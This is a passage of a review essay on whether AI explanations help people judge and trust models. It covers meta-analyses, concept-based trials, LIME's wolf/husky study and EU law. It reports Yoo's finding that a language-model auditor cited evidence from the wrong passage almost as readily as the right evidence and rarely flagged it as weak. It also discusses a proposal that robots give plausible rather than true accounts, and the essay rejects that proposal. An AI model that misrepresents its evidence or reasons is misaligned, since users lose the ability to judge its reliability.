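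In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) used a harder standard: whether a person and a model together do better than the better of the two alone. They re-analysed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis, which had found that the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations on average. When people got explanations but never learned whether their decisions had been right, the combination did worse by 0.31. When they got explanations and were then told the correct answers, it did better by 0.3, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no gain.

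The two meta-analyses are compatible. Suppose a model alone is right 80% of the time, people who see its advice are right 76% of the time, and people who also see explanations are right 77% of the time. Explanations then help slightly, but people who see them are still less accurate than the model alone.

Feedback could plausibly make explanations useful. Suppose people check the patch classifier's answers on photographs where patches appear at random. If they are told the right label each time, they will soon notice that the answer is more likely to be wrong when the heat map highlights a corner. Without the labels, they have to work this out from the heat map alone. But the evidence for feedback is weak, because only 10 of the 74 studies gave it and none assigned it at random. Other differences between the studies may explain the result.

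Individual trials vary around these averages. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025), 4,302 online participants classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. Other researchers still measure how people feel. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their understanding and trust, and people whose sense of understanding rose more also gained more trust. But *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reviewed 20 papers on explainability and found that only some explanations increased trust and reliance, while others slowed people down or left their trust unchanged.

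### Do concepts work better than heat maps?

If hidden layers reveal more than inputs and outputs do, explanations built from them might lead to better decisions. Elisha and colleagues also asked participants to say which concepts they could recognise and to describe them in a word or two, then checked whether different people's descriptions matched. This tests understanding, but the participants made no decisions with the model's help.

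Two trials that did involve decisions used concept bottleneck models. Developers train these networks to detect named concepts, such as "striped chest", and then compute the answer from those concepts alone. Users can read the concepts and change any that look wrong, although the part that detects them is as opaque as any other neural network.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two experiments with 705 people in total. In one, people decided whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, they decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items without feedback. The model got eight of the ten right. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

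| Help given | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts that people could edit | 83% | 83% |

Overall, showing concepts did not significantly improve on showing the answer alone in either experiment. When the model got an email wrong, people who saw only its answer accepted it 45% of the time, while those who also saw fixed concepts accepted it 32% of the time, a difference that was only just significant. The rounded overall averages imply that both groups accepted about 87% of its correct answers. A good explanation should produce this pattern, reducing acceptance of wrong answers but not of correct ones. With the sparrows, people accepted 85% of correct answers without concepts and 90% with them, and the rounded averages imply that acceptance of wrong answers did not fall.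 Neither change was statistically significant.

About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. Excluding them raised the editing group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the answer-only group's 79%. The people who edited may just have been more careful, but excluding non-editors made no such difference with emails. In both experiments, those who edited rated the model lower than the answer-only group did on whether it could beat a human novice, so the most accurate group in the sparrow experiment was not the one most confident in the model.

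Participants had little at stake, since at worst they would miss a £5 bonus for the five most accurate people in each group. By the standard of Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, the study is therefore weak evidence about trust, but it is still good evidence about how people use concepts.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with experience in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. All of them saw editable concepts, and half also saw heat maps. Those with heat maps were right 81.7% of the time, against 75.0% for the others. With six people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). Nobody saw heat maps without concepts, so the study doesn't show which works better alone.

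Furby and colleagues also measured trust by how often the experts agreed with the model's first answer, which was right for 70% of the images. Agreement was 65.6% on images where the experts had edited concepts and 81.8% on the rest. The researchers take this as a sign that editing brought trust closer to the model's accuracy. But a person can agree with a model 70% of the time and still agree when it is wrong, and the experts may have edited concepts because they already disagreed. Experts who edited were about as accurate as those who did not, at 78.6% and 78.0%.

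In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with a model's suggestions. Concepts raised accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with a good model, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a worse one. Each group had only 13 players, and the combined improvement was barely significant even on a one-sided test.

Evidence from hidden layers can also make a conclusion look better supported than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a language model write audit reports on 60 policy passages, using evidence from inside another model. As a control, Yoo swapped in internal evidence from the wrong passage. The reports cited almost as many items of this evidence as of the correct evidence, an average of 9.65 compared with 10.13. Reviewers judged that 39 of the 60 reports were largely correct about the passage but seriously misused the evidence, and only three of those 39 included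 a warning that the evidence was weak. The auditor was a language model, but the same control would work with people. If the heat map for a different photograph convinces them just as much as the right one, the heat map does not justify their confidence.

### The wolf and the husky

The claim that explanations help people trust models correctly owes much to three experiments in the paper by Ribeiro and colleagues that introduced LIME. One used the classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" partly by their headers. It was right on 94.0% of unseen posts but 57.3% of pages from websites on the two subjects. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Online workers compared the two versions' explanations for a few posts and chose the version they expected to do better in the real world. They generally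 chose the second, whereas choosing by accuracy on the posts would have favoured the first. But every group saw explanations of some kind, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have chosen from the posts and the classifiers' answers alone.

In the second experiment, people with no training in machine learning marked words in the explanations that the classifier should ignore. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and repeated the process with new people. After three rounds of less than four minutes each, the classifier did considerably better on the websites. This is good evidence that explanations can help people repair a model, because the improvement showed up in the model's behaviour.

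In the third and best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations.

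| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students rightly trusted the classifier less after seeing the explanations, and they could say why. But they all saw a bad classifier, so trust could have fallen just as far with a good one if explanations make people warier of every model. Looking at the pictures a second time may also have helped, and no group did so without explanations. The shortcut was also unusually easy to recognise, because anyone can see snow in a highlighted region and knows that it isn't part of a wolf.

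Larger controlled studies produced less encouraging results. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues summarise a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues as finding that even data scientists could develop unwarranted trust. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's advice whether or not it was right. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices using a simple linear model. People who could see the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely when that would have helped. Seeing the workings also made them less able to spot the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

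### Explanations, readable models or test results?

Ribeiro and colleagues present explanations as a way to assess trust, and their experiments support this when a flaw is easy to see and the user is looking for one. The meta-analyses, by contrast, mostly cover people who make repeated decisions with an explanation beside each answer. Engineers looking for shortcuts a model has learned can gain a lot from an explanation that would barely help a clerk processing applications. The small average effect is a good reason not to expect explanations to protect the clerk from wrong advice.

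Others hold that only readable models deserve trust. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because otherwise it could replace the model. Rudin also argued that readable models often predict just as well on structured data, such as a table of a person's medical or financial details. Lobet and Chiaromonte extend the case to images. They require the scores in an explanation to exist inside the model, to produce the prediction directly through a simple operation, and to apply to features people understand. Their networks are meant to meet these requirements by adding up features, each multiplied by a coefficient that the network computes anew for every input.

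A patch classifier of this kind would show exactly how much the corner pixels added to the dog score, but not why their coefficients were so large. The coefficients depend on the whole photograph, so the patch or the dog might have raised them. Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that their design moves the black box from the features to the coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues also raise the practical objection that short, readable models do not suit text.

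Readability also doesn't ensure that people will use a model well. The apartment-price model was completely readable, yet people missed its large mistakes. The case for readable models is much stronger when someone needs the real reason for a decision. Sheh and Monteath (2018) argue in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that accident investigators and regulators need explanations from the process that made the decision, while a service robot explaining a detour can give any plausible account that fits its behaviour. They are right about investigators. But they also suggest that an account the robot's user will accept may be better than a true one, and this would lead users to keep trusting the robot when its performance got worse.

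People can also trust a model based on its performance, without an explanation, as they do with many medicines. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues describe three sources of such evidence: an expert's judgement, records of how the model did in actual use, and test sets. A test set can address a specific worry. For instance, if a model is equally accurate for large, representative samples of two racial groups, that is some evidence that it does not discriminate between them. All of this evidence depends on the evaluation matching future cases and on the measure capturing what people care about.

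The newsgroup classifier shows how easily test accuracy can mislead, since its 94% accuracy was correct for its test set but didn't carry over to websites. Testing it on the websites revealed this without any explanation, so a better test would have been enough. But someone first had to suspect the original test, and LIME's list of words from message headers was a good reason to. On current evidence, performance on well-chosen tests is the better basis for deciding how far to rely on a model, and explanations are most useful for choosing those tests.

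### What EU law requires

EU law gives explanation rights to people affected by decisions, rather than to the people who use a model. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, someone on whom a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's non-binding preamble. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually used on their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

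Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant adverse effects, even when a person makes the final decision, but only where other EU law does not already provide it. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the systems too much.

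An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, in a section on remedies, so it is less clear whether that right is postponed too. Neither right prescribes an explanation method or a test of faithfulness. Like the US rules on credit notices, both let companies decide how to find the reasons they give.
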